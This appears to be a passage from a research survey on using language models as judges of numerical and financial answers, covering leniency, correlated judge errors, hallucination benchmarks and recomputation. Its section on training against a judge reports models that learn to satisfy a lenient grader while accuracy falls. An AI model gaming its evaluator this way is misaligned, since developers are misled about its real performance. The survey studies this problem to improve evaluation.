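To measure leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability *P*<sub>c</sub>, and otherwise replies "correct" with probability *P*<sub>+</sub>. A *P*<sub>+</sub> above 0.5 means that the judge is lenient. The model implies these error rates:

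false acceptance = (1 − *P*<sub>c</sub>) × *P*<sub>+</sub>

false rejection = (1 − *P*<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>+</sub>)

| Judge | *P*<sub>c</sub> | *P*<sub>+</sub> | Implied false acceptance | Implied false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | Under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

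JudgeLM, a small model trained for grading, is one of the least reliable judges overall, but it marks fewer wrong answers as correct than any other judge in this table.

The estimates for the best judges conflict with another of the study's findings, that these judges tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances. At the rates in the table, Llama 3 70B would make more false rejections only if over 90% of the answers were correct, which is unlikely because several of the models that wrote them were small. The formula is better evidence of leniency in the weaker judges than in the best ones.

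#### What SLMJury adds

More recently, Laddha and colleagues found that roughly 60% to 65% of the errors by their three best judges were false acceptances. This share can understate how lenient a judge is, because most answers in these tests are correct and only wrong answers can be falsely accepted. Suppose a judge grades 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, rejecting four of the correct answers and accepting six of the wrong ones. False acceptances make up 60% of its errors, but it accepted 30% of the wrong answers and rejected only 5% of the correct ones.

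However, some of the false acceptances in *SLMJURY* may not be the judges' mistakes. A program marked each answer right or wrong, and it marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find the final choice. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, all three judges scored between 87.8% and 88.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, they scored between 79.4% and 79.5%. Comparing a chosen option with the gold option should be easy, and separate mistakes would be unlikely to produce such similar scores, so the program may have mislabelled the same answers for every judge.

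On GSM8K, where the gold answer is a plain number, the same judges graded 98% to 99% of answers correctly. The 60% to 65% range covers all eight sets of questions, so it is a poor measure of how often these judges accept a wrong number.

#### Judges that are too strict

Other judges make more false rejections. The table lists several that had the gold answer, including GPT-4o-mini from the earlier comparison on Google questions.

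| Judge | Questions | Share of errors that were false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Conversations in English | 77% |
| Best three in *SLMJURY* | Mathematics, science and general reasoning | 60% to 65% |
| POLLUX | Conversations in Russian | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | General knowledge | 11% |
| Judge in *Beyond Case Law* | Law | 8% |

The first and third rows come from Shevtsova and colleagues and count only errors that changed the final verdict. The two judges graded different languages, so the difference between them may not be due to the models alone.

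In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. People considered 72% of the answers correct, so the judge rejected 15% of the correct ones and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions, was even stricter, rejecting 39.2% of correct answers and accepting 2.0% of deliberately corrupted ones.

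Much of the difference seems to come from how the judges treat incomplete answers. The legal judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the gold answer but lacked detail, while Thakur and colleagues' judges accepted such answers. POLLUX also often marked correct answers as incomplete. Developers can prevent some of these disagreements by specifying in the prompt whether a figure without a unit or time period should pass.

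Leniency may be more widespread when judges have no gold answer to compare against. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task. Such errors outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Some judges even accept answers with no relevant content.

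### Why extra judges help less than expected

A majority vote among several judges should cancel out individual mistakes only if the judges make different ones. Suppose each judge accepts 10% of wrong answers. If three judges err independently, the chance that at least two accept a wrong answer is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that the judges' errors have a correlation ρ. A simple model assumes that all the judges give the same verdict in a share ρ of cases and vote independently in the rest. The table uses ρ = 0.391, the average correlation between pairs of judges in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

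| Number of judges | Wrong answers accepted if errors are independent | Wrong answers accepted if ρ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.0% |

Nine correlated judges are still better than one, but they accept more than forty times as many wrong answers as nine independent judges would. Adding more judges would barely help, because the rate at which they accept wrong answers can't fall below 0.391 × 10%, or 3.9%.

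Kohli expresses the same problem as an effective number of votes. For *k* judges it is

*k*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The items appear to concern whether one text supports or contradicts another, so the correlation between judges' errors could be quite different for numerical answers. Some of the 51 items may also have had a wrong gold label, which would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

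Laddha and colleagues found almost no gain from voting. Their best panel of three judges graded 89.61% of answers correctly, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could the suspected labelling faults, since voting can't correct a wrong label. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after debating their verdicts, lower than the 87.8% for one copy alone. When the copies disagreed at first, the one with the right verdict often switched to the others' wrong verdict.

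More elaborate ways of combining votes have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi cite one method that beat majority voting on most tests, but in Kohli's study, combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. For numerical answers, adding a rule-based checker is probably more useful than adding another language model.

### Training a model to satisfy a judge

So far, the answers have not depended on the judge. They do when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge accepts. Wang's October 2026 study tested this with two small Qwen models on GSM8K. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and training made the ones the judge scored highly more likely. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no gold answer.

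The table shows four of the twelve combinations of judge and model, before training and after 150 steps, on problems not used in training.

| Judge | Model in training | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

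None of the four models gave more correct answers, and two got worse, although all four appeared to improve when measured only by the judge's verdicts.

Wang repeated the training with rewards for correct answers instead of rewards from a judge. The larger model improved by about five points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model still didn't measurably improve, but it didn't collapse as it had under the weakest judge.

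The accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge in the study, accepted one that correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41. Wang sampled 40 accepted wrong answers for each of three judges. Only 9 to 12 in each sample were arithmetic slips like this, and they were no more common in the weaker judges' samples. Many of the other answers set up the problem incorrectly.

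A gold answer of 41 would make that mistake easy to catch, but it doesn't remove the risk. Gupta and Joshi describe training with a judge that compared answers with references. The judge's scores stopped tracking true accuracy after about 450 steps. In another study they cite, judges that were right at most 81% of the time made the trained model worse, while those right at least 92% of the time improved it.

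A milder version of the problem could arise without any training. If developers try many prompts or models and keep whichever the judge scores highest, they may select for answers that benefit from the judge's leniency. They could check whether the figures have also become more accurate by grading a separate set of answers, not used in the selection, by hand or with fixed rules.

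## Judging figures when no gold answer exists

When a system answers real users' questions, nobody has written the correct answers in advance. The judge is given the question, the candidate answer, and perhaps the filing or table behind it, and must decide from these whether each figure is supported. Doddapaneni and colleagues' test with planted errors showed that this is much harder than comparing two figures.

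### What the judge has to decide

Suppose the judge has the excerpt from Microsoft's filing and a generated answer about LinkedIn. A figure in that answer could be wrong in three ways.

| Problem | Example | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported figure | "The commercial portion was $3,140 million." | Establish that the excerpt gives no such amount |
| Miscalculated figure | "LinkedIn brought in 5.8% of Microsoft's revenue." | Find $5,259 million and the total of about $110 billion, then divide, which gives 4.8% |
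| Real figure that answers another question | LinkedIn's revenue for 2019, in reply to a question about 2018 | Work out which year, product or measure the question calls for |

An unsupported figure is hard to reject, because the evidence may be in a part of the filing the judge wasn't given. *FinGround*, a system that checks financial answers against filings, therefore labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If it finds no evidence, it searches again instead of accepting the claim. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean test, similarly separates errors made when the documents contain the answer from fabrications made when they don't.

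With no gold answer to compare against, the judge prompt in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) supplies a financial text, a list of key facts from it, and the summary to be graded. The prompt defines ten kinds of error, including wrong numbers and confused dates. GPT-4.1 gives two separate verdicts on the summary, which fails if either verdict is that it contains a hallucination. This rule catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

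False alarms also add up within a long answer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 6% of correct figures, close to the false positive rate *FinGround* reports. If the mistakes were independent, an answer with ten correct figures would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Developers who check every figure separately therefore need a much lower error rate per figure than those who grade one final result.

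### How well models find errors in financial documents

*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise hallucinated answers about US company and fund filings. The model is given a question, an answer and a passage and decides whether the passage supports the answer. Llama-3.3-70B wrote both the faithful and hallucinated answers from passages of about 500 tokens, and human annotators checked the starting set. The team then surrounded each passage with more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, and placed the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

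*PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, Thrift's (2026) summary for users of accounting software, gives the main results for the short passages. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest F1, at 0.916, but it was grading answers it had written itself. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering came second, at 0.882, ahead of every closed model in the test. The version without reasoning got 0.848, and Qwen2.5-7B did only slightly better than guessing. Longer documents lowered the scores.

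An F1 of 0.88 is less impressive than it looks, because an answer's length often reveals whether it is hallucinated. Chen and colleagues found that, across 15,443 pairs of hallucinated and faithful answers from PHANTOM, the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Every hallucinated answer had at least 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer.

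A program could therefore flag every answer of 28 words or more without reading the filing. It would catch all the hallucinations and wrongly flag at most half of the faithful answers, for an F1 of at least 0.80. The models in the original test probably didn't rely on length, since nobody had told them about the pattern. Ji and colleagues consider training on this data a promising remedy, but a trained model could easily learn the pattern, which makes its improvement hard to interpret.

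PHANTOM also tests more than figures, since 29% of its hallucinated answers contain no digits. To examine different errors separately, Chen and colleagues generated new hallucinations in nine categories, such as wrong numbers, wrong dates and invented regulations. Their first detector missed 5.3% to 46.8% of these, depending on the category. A second version was right 95.6% of the time, but its prompt included the correct answer, so this result doesn't apply to live use.

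The first detector caught subtle edits more reliably than large rewrites. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that judges of mathematics accept near misses most often, but the two studies probably measure different things. For example, changing 5,259 to 9,259 is a small edit to the text but a large numerical error.

#### FinED-Bench

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, FinED-Bench, in which the model receives a whole document and has to find the errors itself. The main set has 973 Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. Some are obvious, such as the date 30 February. Others require financial knowledge to spot, such as when one valuation ratio is confused with another. The hardest require reasoning across the document, such as when the text gives growth of 10.9% and a later table shows 5.7%.

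GPT-4o did best of the models, with an overall F1 of 48%, compared with 64% for human reviewers. Its F1 was 38% on errors that need financial reasoning. The model and the reviewers failed in different ways.

| Type of error | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Human precision | Human recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 39% | 79% | 83% | 61% |
| Financial knowledge | 43% | 52% | 85% | 45% |
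| Financial reasoning | 28% | 57% | 85% | 44% |

GPT-4o found more errors than the people did in every category, but most of its flags were wrong. A company could still use it for a first check if someone had time to review every flag, but it would be a poor choice for blocking answers automatically.

The low precision may exaggerate the number of false alarms. A flag counted as correct only if the model quoted the faulty sentence and named the right type of error. Some flags may have pointed to real mistakes that nobody planted, since He and colleagues counted 187 errors in a comparison sample of 50 real documents. However, GPT-4o had written and screened the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

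These models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the others include GPT-3.5 and several small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-14B's F1 on financial reasoning errors from 17% to 29%. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to what a leading model could do at the end of 2026.

*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one part, models look for one to three errors hidden in a long Chinese financial text, and in another they check statements against a database of company figures. The leading closed models did well overall. Open models were consistently weaker at finding and correcting errors in text, and models trained for finance lacked basic checking skills. The score for the first part combines finding an error with explaining and correcting it, so it isn't comparable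 with the F1 scores from FinED-Bench.

#### When more evidence makes the judge worse

Giving a judge more evidence can make its judgments worse if some of that evidence is wrong. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested six kinds of detector on 755 answers about the annual reports of large US companies. With only the text, the best detectors had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.86. The researchers then added short facts that a language model had extracted from the same reports, with the extraction errors left uncorrected.

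With the extra facts, most detectors' Matthews correlation, which measures how closely the verdicts follow the true labels, fell by 44% to 84%. For detectors that compared embeddings, it fell by only 9%. These were also among the best detectors without the extra facts. Embedding scores are bad at separating similar figures, so this suggests that few of the errors were single wrong digits.

### Working out a figure from a table

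To catch a miscalculation, a judge has to do the calculation itself. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models do this by hiding figures in the annual reports of large US companies. The model has to supply each missing figure using the rest of the sentence, the sentences on either side, and the company's tables. Some figures only need to be looked up, while others require comparing two years, taking the ratio of two items, or calculating in several steps.

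Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models of mid-2025, had high accuracy overall but got 10% to 20% of the multi-step calculations wrong. Smaller open models got almost none of the hardest ones right. If a judge gets 15% of its own calculations wrong, it will reject about 15% of the correct answers it checks against them. It may also accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the model being graded. Newer models should do better, but both risks remain as long as the judge does the arithmetic itself.

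A pilot for the same study tested whether models can tell when the evidence is sufficient. Financial experts examined 1,124 figures from nine companies' reports and found that a reader could work out only 300 of them from the tables and nearby text. A judge that saw the same limited evidence would have to call nearly three quarters of these genuine figures unverifiable. Developers shouldn't treat "unverifiable" as "wrong" unless the judge has access to the whole filing.

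Three leading models each judged whether each figure was answerable. All three agreed on 914 of the 1,124 figures, and the experts disagreed with only 12 of those verdicts. Majority verdicts were much less reliable. When two models considered a figure answerable and one didn't, the experts sided with the lone model in 23 of 35 cases. Unanimity could therefore help decide which figures need a human check.

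### Real figures that answer another question

The most difficult mistakes involve no false number. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, a user asks for the net inflow into Indian equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. A data tool returns a record whose "growth" field is 84,955, and GPT-4.1 answers that the net inflow was Rs. 84,955 crore.

The answer gave the net inflow as Rs. 84,955 crore, but that figure was the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also includes market gains and losses. The real net inflow was Rs. 29,329 crore, so the answer was 2.9 times the correct figure. A judge that looks for 84,955 in the data will still find it.

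The study uses the term "frame collapse" for when a model settles on one interpretation of an unclear question without establishing that it is right or telling the user. It takes two main forms. A mislabel attaches the user's term to a figure that measures something else, as in the net inflow example. A silent reading gives a figure that is correct under one interpretation but doesn't mention the others. For example, either of two figures could answer "What are the returns?" for one fund, which returned 14.72% a year over three years to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who paid a distributor's commission.

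#### How often the models made these mistakes

The researchers wrote 22 questions and varied the data. When the data listed every possible figure with a clear label, three models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126. When the tool returned a single ambiguous record that didn't contain the requested figure, the same models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, gave 38 and usually pointed out that the figure was missing or asked the user what they meant.

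Better field names were only a partial solution. The researchers gave three small models records whose field names specified exactly what each figure measured. Mislabels fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the record was about a different company or fund, but only from 59 to 57 out of 72 when the figure was closely related to the one the user wanted. For the net inflow question, mislabels rose from 6 to 9 out of 9, although the field name now described the figure as a change in assets.

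These errors can reverse a conclusion. One question was whether a category of funds had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of large Indian companies. The funds returned 8.2%. The record listed the index's return as 7.6%, which excluded dividends. With dividends, the index returned 8.9%, more than the funds. All nine answers based on the ambiguous record said the funds had beaten the index.

A second experiment gave eleven current models a table of a fund's returns for investing once and for investing monthly. Most models reported both figures, but the order of the columns largely determined which came first. When a question didn't specify how the user had invested, the models sometimes assumed one way without saying so. In all 81 such answers on which the two scoring models agreed, the model had assumed a single investment, even though the user had written "I have been investing".

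#### What the judges caught

The researchers then gave two judges 162 answers based on the ambiguous records. There were 44 mislabels, 52 silent readings and 61 acceptable answers, which were right, flagged the problem or asked a question. The other five had confused dates. The table shows the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, the stronger judge. The dictionary explains in neutral terms what each data field measures.

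| Judge knows what the user meant | Judge also sees | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers accepted (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing more | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge, identified 17 of the 44 mislabels when given only the data. Adding the dictionary raised this to 40, but it also raised the number of acceptable answers the judge rejected from 15 to 23.

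Showing the judge the data without the dictionary seems to have done more harm than good, since the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 18 to 43. It probably accepted the additional wrong answers because their figures appeared in the data. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and the result was not consistent across questions, so it needs confirmation. It fits the drop that Kumar and colleagues found with unreliable extra facts.

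The last row is closest to live use, because a judge normally doesn't know what the user had in mind. GPT-6.1 Sol still identified 40 mislabels, but it accepted 42 of the 52 silent readings. Its instructions were to decide whether the answer addressed the question as asked. Each silent reading gave one of several valid answers to a vague question, so the judge had little basis for rejecting it. Overall, the judge accepted 44% of the wrong answers and rejected 28% of the acceptable ones.

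A judge might catch answers that assume one reading of a question without saying so if its prompt required every answer to state its interpretation. Developers could also calculate the correct figure for each possible reading in advance. The study tested neither idea.

A simple program that checked whether every percentage in an answer appeared in the tool's output did no better. In a separate set of trial runs, users who invested monthly asked about their returns, and a tool supplied only the return on a single investment. This misled the model in 35 of 72 answers, and 31 of those 35 passed the program's check.

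Preventing these mistakes may be easier than detecting them, but prevention also has drawbacks. The researchers told one small model to state what the question asked for and what each field measured before it answered. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to 0, and the model asked the user a question in 33 cases instead of 1. Even when the data had clear labels, it asked an unnecessary question in 21 of 53 cases.

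All these results concern Indian mutual funds, and the judges graded answers to only 18 questions. An AI model decided which answers were wrong, although a human with financial training agreed closely with it on a sample of 50 (kappa 0.90). The study is good evidence that a figure can pass a check against its source and still mislead the user, but it doesn't establish how often this happens with real questions.

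### Recomputing figures with code

Language models make arithmetic mistakes, so code can do the judge's calculations instead. *FinGround* first splits an answer into claims and identifies those that depend on a calculation. For each one, it chooses from 47 formula templates, finds the inputs in the filing's tables and repeats the calculation. It accepts the answer's figure if the two results are within 0.5% of each other.

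For LinkedIn's share of revenue, this method should give 4.8% and show that the answer of 5.8% is wrong, regardless of the surrounding text. *FinGround* reports an F1 of 90.2% for claims of this kind.

The remaining errors mostly arise before or after the arithmetic. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts asked 1,847 questions and reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed. More than half involved calculations whose inputs were outside the retrieved text. The analysts could report only the errors they noticed, so the true number may be higher.

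The system also caught only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the truth. This is surprising, because a program that compares a figure with the right table cell should catch a 4% error as easily as a 40% one. The system probably misses these errors because a language model still makes the final decision for most claims. Leaving that decision to code would help whenever the system has found the right cell.

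The false alarms show why a language model is still useful. About half involved words such as "approximately", and nearly a third involved figures that a company had later restated. A program needs a rule for how much error "approximately" allows and a way to determine which version of a restated figure the user wants. A relative tolerance of 0.5% would also reject some correctly rounded small figures, such as 1.2% for 1.24%.

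#### Checking whether a number is justified at all

Recomputing assumes the question has enough information to produce a number. Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026), in *VerifiQuant*, tested a system that checks this first. A judge could use the same checks, although the system itself doesn't judge finished answers.

The system has a library of 250 financial formulas. Each entry lists the required inputs, the limits on their values and the conventions the user must settle, such as whether payments fall at the start or end of a period. A language model chooses the formula and extracts the inputs from the question. Code then checks for missing or implausible values, and the model checks for unsettled conventions. The system runs the formula only if every check passes.

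Ko and colleagues tested it on 250 ordinary questions and 80 trap questions that shouldn't produce a plain number. To make each trap question, they removed a required input, inserted an implausible value, deleted a convention or asked for something outside the system's scope. All three systems in the table use Gemini 2.5 Flash and can see the same formulas.

| System | Trap questions wrongly given a number | Ordinary questions answered | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
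|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes and runs a program | 48.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Same, with the checks described in the prompt | 27.5% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 84.0% | 81.2% |

Correct arithmetic can still produce a wrong answer when the question contains a wrong figure. In one test, Ko and colleagues changed a share's previous price to $2.50. The first system's program calculated a weekly gain of 6,500%, as did the version with the checks in its prompt. VerifiQuant stopped because its formula for price changes has a limit of 200%.

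Its advantage was greatest when conventions were unsettled. It gave an unjustified number in 22% of those cases, compared with 80% for the system with the longer prompt. When inputs were missing, the longer prompt was enough to keep that system from ever giving a number.

In another version, a language model read the requirements for each formula as text, went through the same checks one at a time, and then wrote its own program. It wrongly gave a number for 8.8% of the traps, which is about as good as VerifiQuant, so code was not the main reason for the improvement on the traps. It answered fewer of the ordinary questions, 74.8% instead of 84.0%, mostly because some of its programs failed to run. A judge may therefore work much better with a specific list of conditions to check one by one than with a general instruction to look for problems.

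The traps favour VerifiQuant because Ko and colleagues built them from the same formula entries that VerifiQuant uses to detect them. So they had five people with financial training label 80 new questions, 46 of which called for something other than a number. VerifiQuant gave a number for 4 of these 46 and the system with the longer prompt did so for 6, a difference too small to show which system does better. VerifiQuant also answered only 7 of the 34 questions that called for a number. For most of the other 27, its library had no suitable formula.

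#### What recomputation can't catch

VerifiQuant gave a wrong number on 2.8% of the ordinary questions, no better than the 2.4% for the system that only wrote a program. Its mistakes came from choosing the wrong formula, reading the wrong input or overlooking an unsettled convention. A wrong input passes every check if it is within the limits. For example, if the model reads LinkedIn's revenue from the 2019 column, the code will correctly calculate a share for the wrong year.

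Repeating a calculation can make a wrong answer look more reliable. In another experiment from *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, an investor living outside India asked how much they would receive after selling a fund. The correct amount was Rs. 536,350, because the fund has to withhold tax for non-residents. A calculation tool treated the investor as a resident of India and returned a figure about Rs. 16,500 too high.

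Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's status in all 15 runs but still repeated the tool's wrong figure in 14. Recomputing the amount with the same tool would have reproduced the error every time. The researchers had chosen this model because it had failed in earlier trials. Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered correctly in all 20 runs on this case and a similar one.

A recomputed figure is therefore useful evidence only if the checker chooses the formula, inputs and assumptions independently of the system it is checking. Otherwise both will make the same mistake. The judge can help by comparing the question's wording with a definition of each input, much as GPT-6.1 Sol did with the dictionary.

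The check is also easier if the system records which table cell, period and rule it used. Payzun and colleagues recommend this kind of "grey-box" evaluation, which examines the retrieved passages and summaries of tool use along with the answer. A program can then confirm that 5,259 came from the LinkedIn row and the 2018 column, so a person or a language model judge only has to decide whether that is the figure the user wanted.
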